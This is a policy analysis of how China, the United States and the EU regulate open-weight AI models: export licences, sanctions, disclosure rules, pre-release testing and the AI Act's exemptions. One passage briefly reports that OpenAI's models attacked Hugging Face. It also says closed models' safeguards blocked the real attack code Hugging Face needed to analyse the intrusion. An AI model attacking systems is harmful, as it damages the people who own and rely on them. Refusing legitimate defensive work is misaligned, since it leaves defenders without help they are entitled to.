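The draft has prompted four explanations, and they aren't mutually exclusive.

Protecting know-how best explains the rule for large models, which ChinaTalk classes among those aimed mainly at intellectual property. It makes sense for the rule to cover unpublished code but not what a company has already published, because the government gains nothing by guarding published secrets. It also makes sense to leave out sales of online access, which reveal little.

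The requirement to register changes of ownership supports the same conclusion. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, and the Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk argues that a similar deal would need an export licence under the new rules, and that a company couldn't avoid the rules by moving to another country.

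The ministry itself cites **security**. A spokesperson told Global Times that some of the technologies could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. This explains the bans on malicious code, and perhaps the licences for tools that find software flaws. It doesn't explain the size threshold well, because the number of parameters is a weak guide to what a model can do in an attack. Automatic licences also wouldn't keep a dangerous model from criminals unless officials were prepared to make exceptions.

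The China specialist Graham Webster wrote *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) in August, two months before the draft. He doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt a crackdown, because Chinese people have to prove their identity to use the platforms that reach a large audience, and the state watches those platforms closely. The models also have political limits trained into them, and the hardware to run the most capable ones can cost millions of dollars. Webster thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests could change officials' minds, but infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials had not yet seen an unacceptable risk.

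The explanation that should worry foreign users most is that China wants **bargaining power**. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies, such as methods for processing rare earths and making magnets, that give China leverage because other countries depend on it. The government added recommendation algorithms in 2020, when the United States was threatening to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American assets. The ministry now also promises easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, and this would reward countries for joining.

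But models give a government less leverage than magnets do. A car factory uses up its magnets and has to buy more, while a firm that has downloaded Qwen needs nothing from China until it wants a newer model. Threatening to withhold newer models would work best on organisations that need an open model close to the frontier.

The ministry describes the revision as routine management. It has changed the catalogue many times since 2001 and says this change isn't aimed at any country. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* argue that China has to update the list regularly now that it exports technology as well as importing it.

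The choice of technologies isn't routine, although the procedure is, apart from the immediate registration. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the draft was "more than routine maintenance" because it targets industries in which China has a growing advantage. The ministry had also been working on it for months. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from 21 July that officials were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) about limiting transfers abroad.

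Four days before that report, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagrees with observers who took this as a promise that China would keep publishing its models, because Xi next stressed the need to "ensure security and controllability" and ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" also dates from a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

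The October draft supports his view. In its answers to questions, the ministry repeats both of Xi's phrases almost word for word, with control first and openness second. The draft would give open releases an easy route but still put them through a licensing system, so officials could decide later how strict to be. They have reasons to stay lenient, since open models win China goodwill abroad and undercut American companies' prices. Whatever the government intended, it would gain some bargaining power, because it could refuse a licence during a dispute unrelated to AI.

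### What Beijing could stop

The government can already stop a release. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* explains that under the Foreign Trade Law the Ministry of Commerce, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, can temporarily restrict a technology that isn't in the catalogue. Officials can also simply call a company. The draft adds a regular procedure under which someone in government must be told before each large release.

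If officials started refusing licences, Chinese companies couldn't legally publish new weights above the thresholds. They also couldn't give foreign hosts unpublished code for running a model faster, or private copies for a particular customer. Technical help might need permission too, because engineers in China who advise people abroad can count as exporting technology. Lawyers disagree about whether each update to a model already installed abroad is a new export.

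If the Chinese government refused to license exports, all the Chinese suppliers would be affected together. Competition among Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai therefore protects users much better against a change in one company's business plan than against a change in Chinese policy. As an illustration, if each of the four companies has an independent 20% chance of ending its open releases next year, the chance that all four stop is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If there is also a 20% chance that the government forbids such releases, the chance that all four stop rises to about 20%.

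The thresholds will also cover more models over time. Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, The Straits Times reports, and ChinaTalk expects the next large models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai to pass 2 trillion. The ministry says it will remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, so it may raise the thresholds. If it doesn't, nearly every new Chinese flagship model will need a licence within a year or two, but most small Qwen models still won't.

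A licence rule would not remove the copies people already have. China's government could order Alibaba to remove models from ModelScope and tell Chinese companies to delete their pages on Hugging Face, but it has no authority over Hugging Face or the many people abroad who could upload the files again.

Customers who rent Kimi K3 from Amazon have less secure access, because the Chinese government could press Moonshot to end its agreement with Amazon. Amazon would still have the model's files, but it would have to stop selling access or risk a lawsuit.

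## How the United States and the European Union regulate open weights

China's government can stop Moonshot from publishing its next model, but other governments can only decide what their own companies, agencies and courts do with the weights. By late November 2026 the United States had relied mostly on voluntary arrangements and threats. The European Union has binding rules for the makers of large models, but it may struggle to enforce them against a company with no assets in Europe.

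### Where a government can intervene

A government can try to influence whether a model is published, how it is hosted and used, whether public bodies buy it, or what alternatives are available.

| What the tool acts on | Example | Who gains control | Who loses control | Does it work once copies exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | A test or licence before release | The government | The maker | Only for future models |
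| Hosting | Sanctions that stop cloud companies from selling a model | The government | Hosts and their customers | Yes for large hosts, no for private copies |
| Using | A ban on running Chinese models, or a duty to disclose them | The government, or customers in the case of disclosure | Companies that use the models | Only for companies that obey or that officials can find |
| Buying | A rule against Chinese models in government offices | The government, over its own systems | Suppliers | Yes |
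| Funding an alternative | Chips, data or money for domestic open models | New makers and their users | Nobody directly | Yes |

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. For the largest models, the best chokepoint is probably hosting. Most people who use Kimi K3 rent access to it, and officials can write to a few dozen cloud companies far more easily than they can inspect millions of laptops. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model can run on a laptop, so it has no hosting chokepoint.

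### What is already law in the United States

Federal rules generally don't stop a private American company from running a Chinese open-weight model. US export rules exclude publicly available software and technology, so an American company that publishes its weights generally needs no licence for foreigners to download them, whereas Anthropic needed one in June to let a Canadian use Fable 5.

The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to send that company American goods or technology. It listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025. Z.ai kept publishing models and Americans kept downloading them, because the list restricts only what a company can receive. A listing can still make a company's next model harder to train.

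Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025. Federal agencies have been less consistent. A US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused its developer of copying Anthropic's technology, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

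| Measure | Acts on | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of published technology from export rules | Publishing | In force |
| Government tests before release | Publishing | Voluntary, and reportedly not yet for open weights |
| Entity listing of Z.ai | Training of future models | In force since January 2025 |
| Sanctions on other Chinese developers | Hosting, training | Threatened |
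| Disclosure of Chinese models | Using | Under discussion |
| State bans on DeepSeek | Buying | In force on government devices |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Alternatives | A House subcommittee approved it in September |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Distillation of closed models | A House committee approved it in April |

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* is a bill that aims to prevent foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed American models, according to Congress Docket (2026). The bill would not stop Americans from running models that Chinese companies have already published.

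### Voluntary tests without open weights

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to let the government preview powerful new models before public release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. At a closed meeting on 4 August, officials told American companies that the resulting tests would not cover the open-weight models their Chinese rivals were developing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported an exemption for open models.

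The exemption may be temporary. The Russian technology site iXBT relayed a Wired report of 12 August that the White House planned to include open models once they reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Wired cited a White House official and people familiar with the discussions. A company can submit a model for up to 30 days of classified government tests of its hacking ability. The order forbids officials to treat this as a licence. When iXBT wrote, the government had not published the thresholds for open models or a list of the models it would cover.

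The government loses less than it might seem by leaving out Chinese models, because the programme is voluntary and Moonshot has little reason to give American officials an unreleased model. Once the weights are public, the government can test them without the developer's permission, as its testing agency CAISI did with GLM-5.2. It can't use the results to stop the release, but the voluntary programme doesn't give it that power either.

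The exemption is a bigger loss for American open models, because their makers might agree to a test and act on the results before releasing the weights. It also gives American companies with closed models a commercial reason to object. If they held back a finished model for the full 30 days and Chinese developers did not wait, they would lose about a month of a six-month lead, although they could do much of their own testing during that month.

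The Straits Times called the exemption a setback for Dario Amodei, who wants mandatory government reviews of open and closed models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, opposes mandatory reviews and predicted that any system for them would be out of date within 48 hours. That objection applies best to a fixed list of test questions. A requirement to let the government run its newest tests before release would not go out of date in the same way.

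### Sanctions, disclosure and the House investigation

On 23 July, days after Moonshot launched K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List. Four months later, Reuters reported that officials had stopped short of punishing any Chinese companies over the dispute.

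Of the two penalties Bessent mentioned, placing Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to get American chips and technology, and would affect users only through later models. The other, full Treasury sanctions, would forbid Americans to deal with Moonshot and so immediately threaten Amazon's revenue-sharing agreement for K3. Sanctions would have much less effect on a model under a plain MIT licence, which requires no such agreement.

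In November the Treasury and Kratsios's office discussed a milder idea of requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters about the idea, according to AsiaOne, and described it as a way to discourage use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

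A disclosure requirement would cover models that companies have already downloaded, because it applies to the company rather than the file. Officials would still have to decide how much of a product must come from a Chinese model before the company has to disclose it. The coding tool Cursor's Composer 2 model is based on a version of Kimi, and Thomson Reuters runs a version of Qwen that it says it "substantially retrained". Customers might reasonably want to know about both, but they can learn little about how a retrained model behaves from the name of its base model.

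Under the plan, customers would also learn more about where a model comes from than about how risky it is. Airbnb says it runs its few Chinese models through approved American providers and keeps the data separate, but a label reading "uses Qwen" wouldn't distinguish that arrangement from one that sends customers' messages to a server in China. If the aim is to inform customers, a more useful rule would require every company to name its base model, whatever its origin, and say who operates it and what tests it has passed.

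Congress has begun to collect some of this information itself. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China sent letters to Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. DoorDash's co-founder had said the company sends some internal tasks to Kimi. The letters don't change anyone's legal duties, but they can make a company reconsider a supplier. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, welcomed the disclosure idea and said risks remain even when companies run Chinese models on their own computers.

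### What a ban would involve

Senator Josh Hawley took a much harder line in January 2025, when he proposed a bill against importing AI technology from China. In *Where the Weight Lies*, written for the legal publication Lawfare, Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty.

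To ban Chinese models, lawmakers would first have to define what counts as one. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises three cases that are hard to classify: an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, and a derivative hosted in Europe. A company could avoid a ban that excluded derivatives by fine-tuning a model for an afternoon, but a ban that included them would require officials to trace the origins of well over 100,000 versions of Qwen alone.

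Enforcement would be harder against smaller users than against large companies. The government could order American cloud providers to stop selling Kimi, and most would obey the same day. It could order Hugging Face, an American company, to delete the files, but copies would stay on ModelScope and on private drives around the world. Officials would need an informer or a search warrant to stop a business from running a copy on its own server.

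The Commerce Department's 2024 ban on the Russian antivirus program Kaspersky is the nearest precedent. It barred new sales from July and updates from the end of September. The ban also weakened copies that people already had, because an antivirus program soon stops being useful without updates, whereas a model keeps working without them.

A ban would also be challenged in court. Challengers could argue, as Peter Harrell does, that a plain download may be exempt. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that nobody knows yet whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. A rule limited to paid hosting of a sanctioned company's model would be easier to defend because it would regulate a business transaction.

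Even a ban that survived in court would not stop the people governments fear most. A gang that breaks into hospital computers would ignore a law against using K3. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* quotes Amodei's argument that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Law-abiding companies, however, would lose models they use. Nearly half of the founders who answered a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator used open-weight models in their products, according to the letter it published with 178 founders and companies in July. These respondents aren't typical of American business, but a ban would hit such firms hard. JP Schnapper-Casteras, who wrote the Atlantic Council article, is a partner in a venture capital firm, so he has a financial interest in cheap models for start-ups.

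Hugging Face shows what defenders could lose. After OpenAI's models attacked it in July, it tried to analyse the intrusion with closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the real attack code it needed to send them. It instead ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. Uren reports that the company said this took hours instead of the usual days. An American open model of similar ability would have worked as well, if one had been available.

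An American ban on hosting K3 would also affect other countries' sovereignty. A Dutch company that rents the model from Amazon would lose it the day Amazon complied. Hendrix (2026) observed in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* that the June order against Anthropic had already alarmed foreign governments about relying on American AI. A hosting ban would give foreign customers the same reason to avoid American clouds.

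A government could therefore enforce a ban on hosting fairly well, but it would enforce a ban on private use very poorly. Either ban would shift control from American users to the government and make those users more dependent on American companies with closed models. People outside the United States who have the weights could still use and change the models.

### The July letter and Anthropic's answer

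Threats of restrictions prompted an industry campaign. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces an open letter dated 24 July and lists its signatories, who later numbered more than 230. The signatories argue that open weights let companies use cheap models for simple jobs, keep their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They ask for computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared data sets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions". The letter does not mention China, although Chinese companies make most of the models that new restrictions would affect.

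The letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. It argues that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It calls for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms".

Most of the letter's signatories would profit from what it asks for. Amazon and Microsoft rent out open models, Nvidia and AMD sell the chips, and DoorDash and Uber buy AI. Hindustan Times' editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Meta's free models undercut its closed rivals without hurting its advertising business. The editorial also finds OpenAI inconsistent for signing a letter that defends distillation after accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models. That is a little unfair, since the letter distinguishes ordinary distillation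 from unlawful extraction, but it doesn't define the boundary between them, which is what OpenAI and DeepSeek disagree about.

OpenAI and Google had less obvious reasons to sign, because they earn most of their AI income from closed models. They gave up little by signing, and it kept them on good terms with developers. The day before the letter appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not explicitly oppose a ban, although he said that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026).

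Anthropic was the only frontier company that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open weights as a category. He wanted governments to keep powerful chips from authoritarian states, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His main example was biology. He argued that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even when everything goes well.

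Anthropic sells only closed models, so it would gain if these measures slowed open competitors. Fortune reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that he uses fear to win rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. The charge fits Amodei's request for mandatory tests better than his position on a ban. He opposed a ban while admitting that it would protect American AI companies from competition.

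Both sides reject a ban. In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, the software developer Dries Buytaert, a committed supporter of open weights, explains that they disagree about how serious a risk must be before anyone limits a release, and whether such limits would make people safer or mostly give more power to the biggest AI companies.

The letter's standard of demonstrated harm works tolerably well for hacking, where damage tends to come in many separate incidents and defenders can repair software after the first ones. It works badly for biological weapons, where the first demonstrated harm could be a pandemic, so Amodei has the better argument there. His opponents are right that testing costs money and gives whoever runs the tests power over competitors. A law could address both objections by requiring tests only for models above a high capability threshold and having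 a public body pay for and run the tests.

### American open models as a policy

The letter's signatories and Anthropic could both accept more open models from American companies. Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act would make this federal policy. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) records that the bill reached the House on 27 August and that a subcommittee approved it five days later.

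The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would require the Commerce Department to identify barriers to the use of American open models, work with companies to remove those barriers, and publish assessments of leading models from rival states, covering censorship, data security and help with weapons. The department would also compare the American and rival models on cost, performance and adoption. *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026) does not list funding chips or training among these tasks, so the bill would probably help companies choose between existing models more than it would help anyone build new ones.

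Under its definition, a model counts as American if Americans developed it and made it available, but not if a company from a rival state did. It isn't obvious whether this covers most of the large American open models published in the first seven months of 2026, because they were adaptations of Chinese ones. Mistral's models wouldn't qualify, though they would also reduce dependence on China.

American companies have published open models without any such law. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Meta followed with Muse Glimmer a year later, and Nvidia has published the Nemotron family. American companies do best with models that fit on modest hardware. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that more than 30 laptops due this autumn can run models of about 120 billion parameters, the size of the larger gpt-oss. American companies offer less choice near the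 frontier, and the largest Nemotron has a fifth as many parameters as Kimi K3.

Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the US government should make safer open models a national priority so that the country doesn't cede the field to China. Such models would help well-intentioned users such as hospitals and schools, but they would do little about criminals, who can keep choosing the model with the weakest safeguards.

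For users who worry about control, it matters more whether American companies will keep publishing open-weight models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that developers prefer Qwen and DeepSeek partly because American releases are voluntary and irregular, so nobody can plan around the next one. Leading AI companies want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. The paper proposes that, in return, they be required to release capable open-weight models on a schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

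This is the only one of these proposals that would give users some assurance about future weights. It requires a model that is good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and of little use to anyone copying the company's secrets. The institute itself says the range of models that meet all three conditions is narrow. The exemption would also let the few companies that already lead the field coordinate more closely, which would reduce competition at the frontier somewhat while increasing it among less advanced models.

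### The AI Act's rules for open models

The EU's AI Act regulates the makers of general-purpose models, whom it calls providers. Its rules for them took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video.

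A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Many countries' rules don't yet distinguish open-weight models from closed ones, and Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) names the EU's AI Act as a notable exception. The Act exempts open-source providers from having to document the model and appoint a representative, but they must still meet its requirements on copyright and training data. To qualify, a provider has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. These conditions are looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also requires code and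 detailed information about the training data.

The guidelines are still too strict for several well-known models. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use, limits the number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. That almost certainly excludes K3 and Mistral Large 4, whose makers require hosts to obtain such a licence.

A provider also loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of knowing that it will, and can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

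| Model | Does the licence qualify? | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Yes | No | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes, if MIT like R1 | Just below, by Epoch AI's estimate | Probably |
| Mistral Large 4 | No | Only if Mistral used more than about 32 trillion tokens | No |
| Kimi K3 | No | Probably, at about twice the level | No |

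Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro's compute is 3% below the European threshold, a gap well within the estimate's margin of error. That threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft export rules, so K3 would reach the European threshold but not the Chinese one.

Providers of models with systemic risk must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties suit closed models better than open-weight ones. Moonshot can test K3 before release, but it can't see incidents on private servers, and protecting weights it has already published is pointless. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found significant gaps in how the Act and its code of practice deal with open-weight models.

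The Act lets the Commission order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, such an order could remove the weights from the developer's download page and stop European hosts from selling access, but it could not delete copies that people had already downloaded. The Act therefore has most of its effect before release, when it can require a company to test its model and record the results.

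*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of rules in the EU, the United States, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should release advanced models openly. The EU's AI Act specifies what a company must examine before publishing a model, but it doesn't name any capability that would rule out publication.

### A European firm with a Chinese model

Suppose a firm in Munich fine-tunes a Chinese model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, roughly what K3 may have needed, and sells the result to insurers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute:

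2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training a model with 104 billion active parameters, such as K3, takes about 624 billion FLOP per token. A large fine-tuning run on 100 million tokens would use about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or three millionths of the original training compute. To exceed the threshold, the firm would have to train on nearly 11 trillion tokens. That would cost about $23 million on H200 chips at $5 an hour, if each chip performed 400 trillion operations per second.

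If the firm does not know how much compute the maker used for a model with systemic risk, the guidelines instead set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. That halves the limit, but ordinary fine-tuning still uses far less compute.

The Munich firm is therefore not the model's provider, but it is still responsible for its own product. If insurers use the product to price individual life or health policies, the Act classes it as high-risk, and the firm would have to meet separate requirements for testing, records and human oversight once those rules take effect. It might have to do this without knowing what data the base model was trained on.

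The Chinese maker remains the provider of the base model. The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put a model on the EU market, and a free release counts as doing so if it is part of a business. Because the model presumably has systemic risk, the maker must appoint a European representative, who keeps its documents available and deals with the authorities.

If the maker ignores these duties, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alibaba would have reason to pay, because it sells to Europeans through AliExpress and rents out data-centre space in Germany. A smaller developer without European offices or assets could refuse, though it would then find it harder to sign European customers or hosts. In that case, the Commission would have nobody it could easily hold responsible for the base model, because the Munich firm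 wouldn't inherit the maker's duties.

If the maker clearly forbids use of the model in the EU, the guidelines count a company that nevertheless builds it into a product for the European market as the model's provider, rather than the maker. A Chinese developer could therefore escape the Act by adding one sentence to its licence. A European firm that overlooked the sentence would be breaking the licence and would also be responsible for the documentation and safety tests of a model it didn't train.

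A voluntary code of practice gives providers a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The signatories the Commission first published in August 2025 included Mistral, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which make the leading Chinese open models, were not on the list. Companies can join later, and those that don't must still obey the Act.

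The firm can get some protection by contract instead. Cooley notes that companies hosting open models may offer guarantees, support and established security controls. A host in Frankfurt could promise to protect the insurers' data and keep the same version of the model available, but it couldn't say what Moonshot trained the model on or whether Moonshot tested it for the risks listed in the Act.
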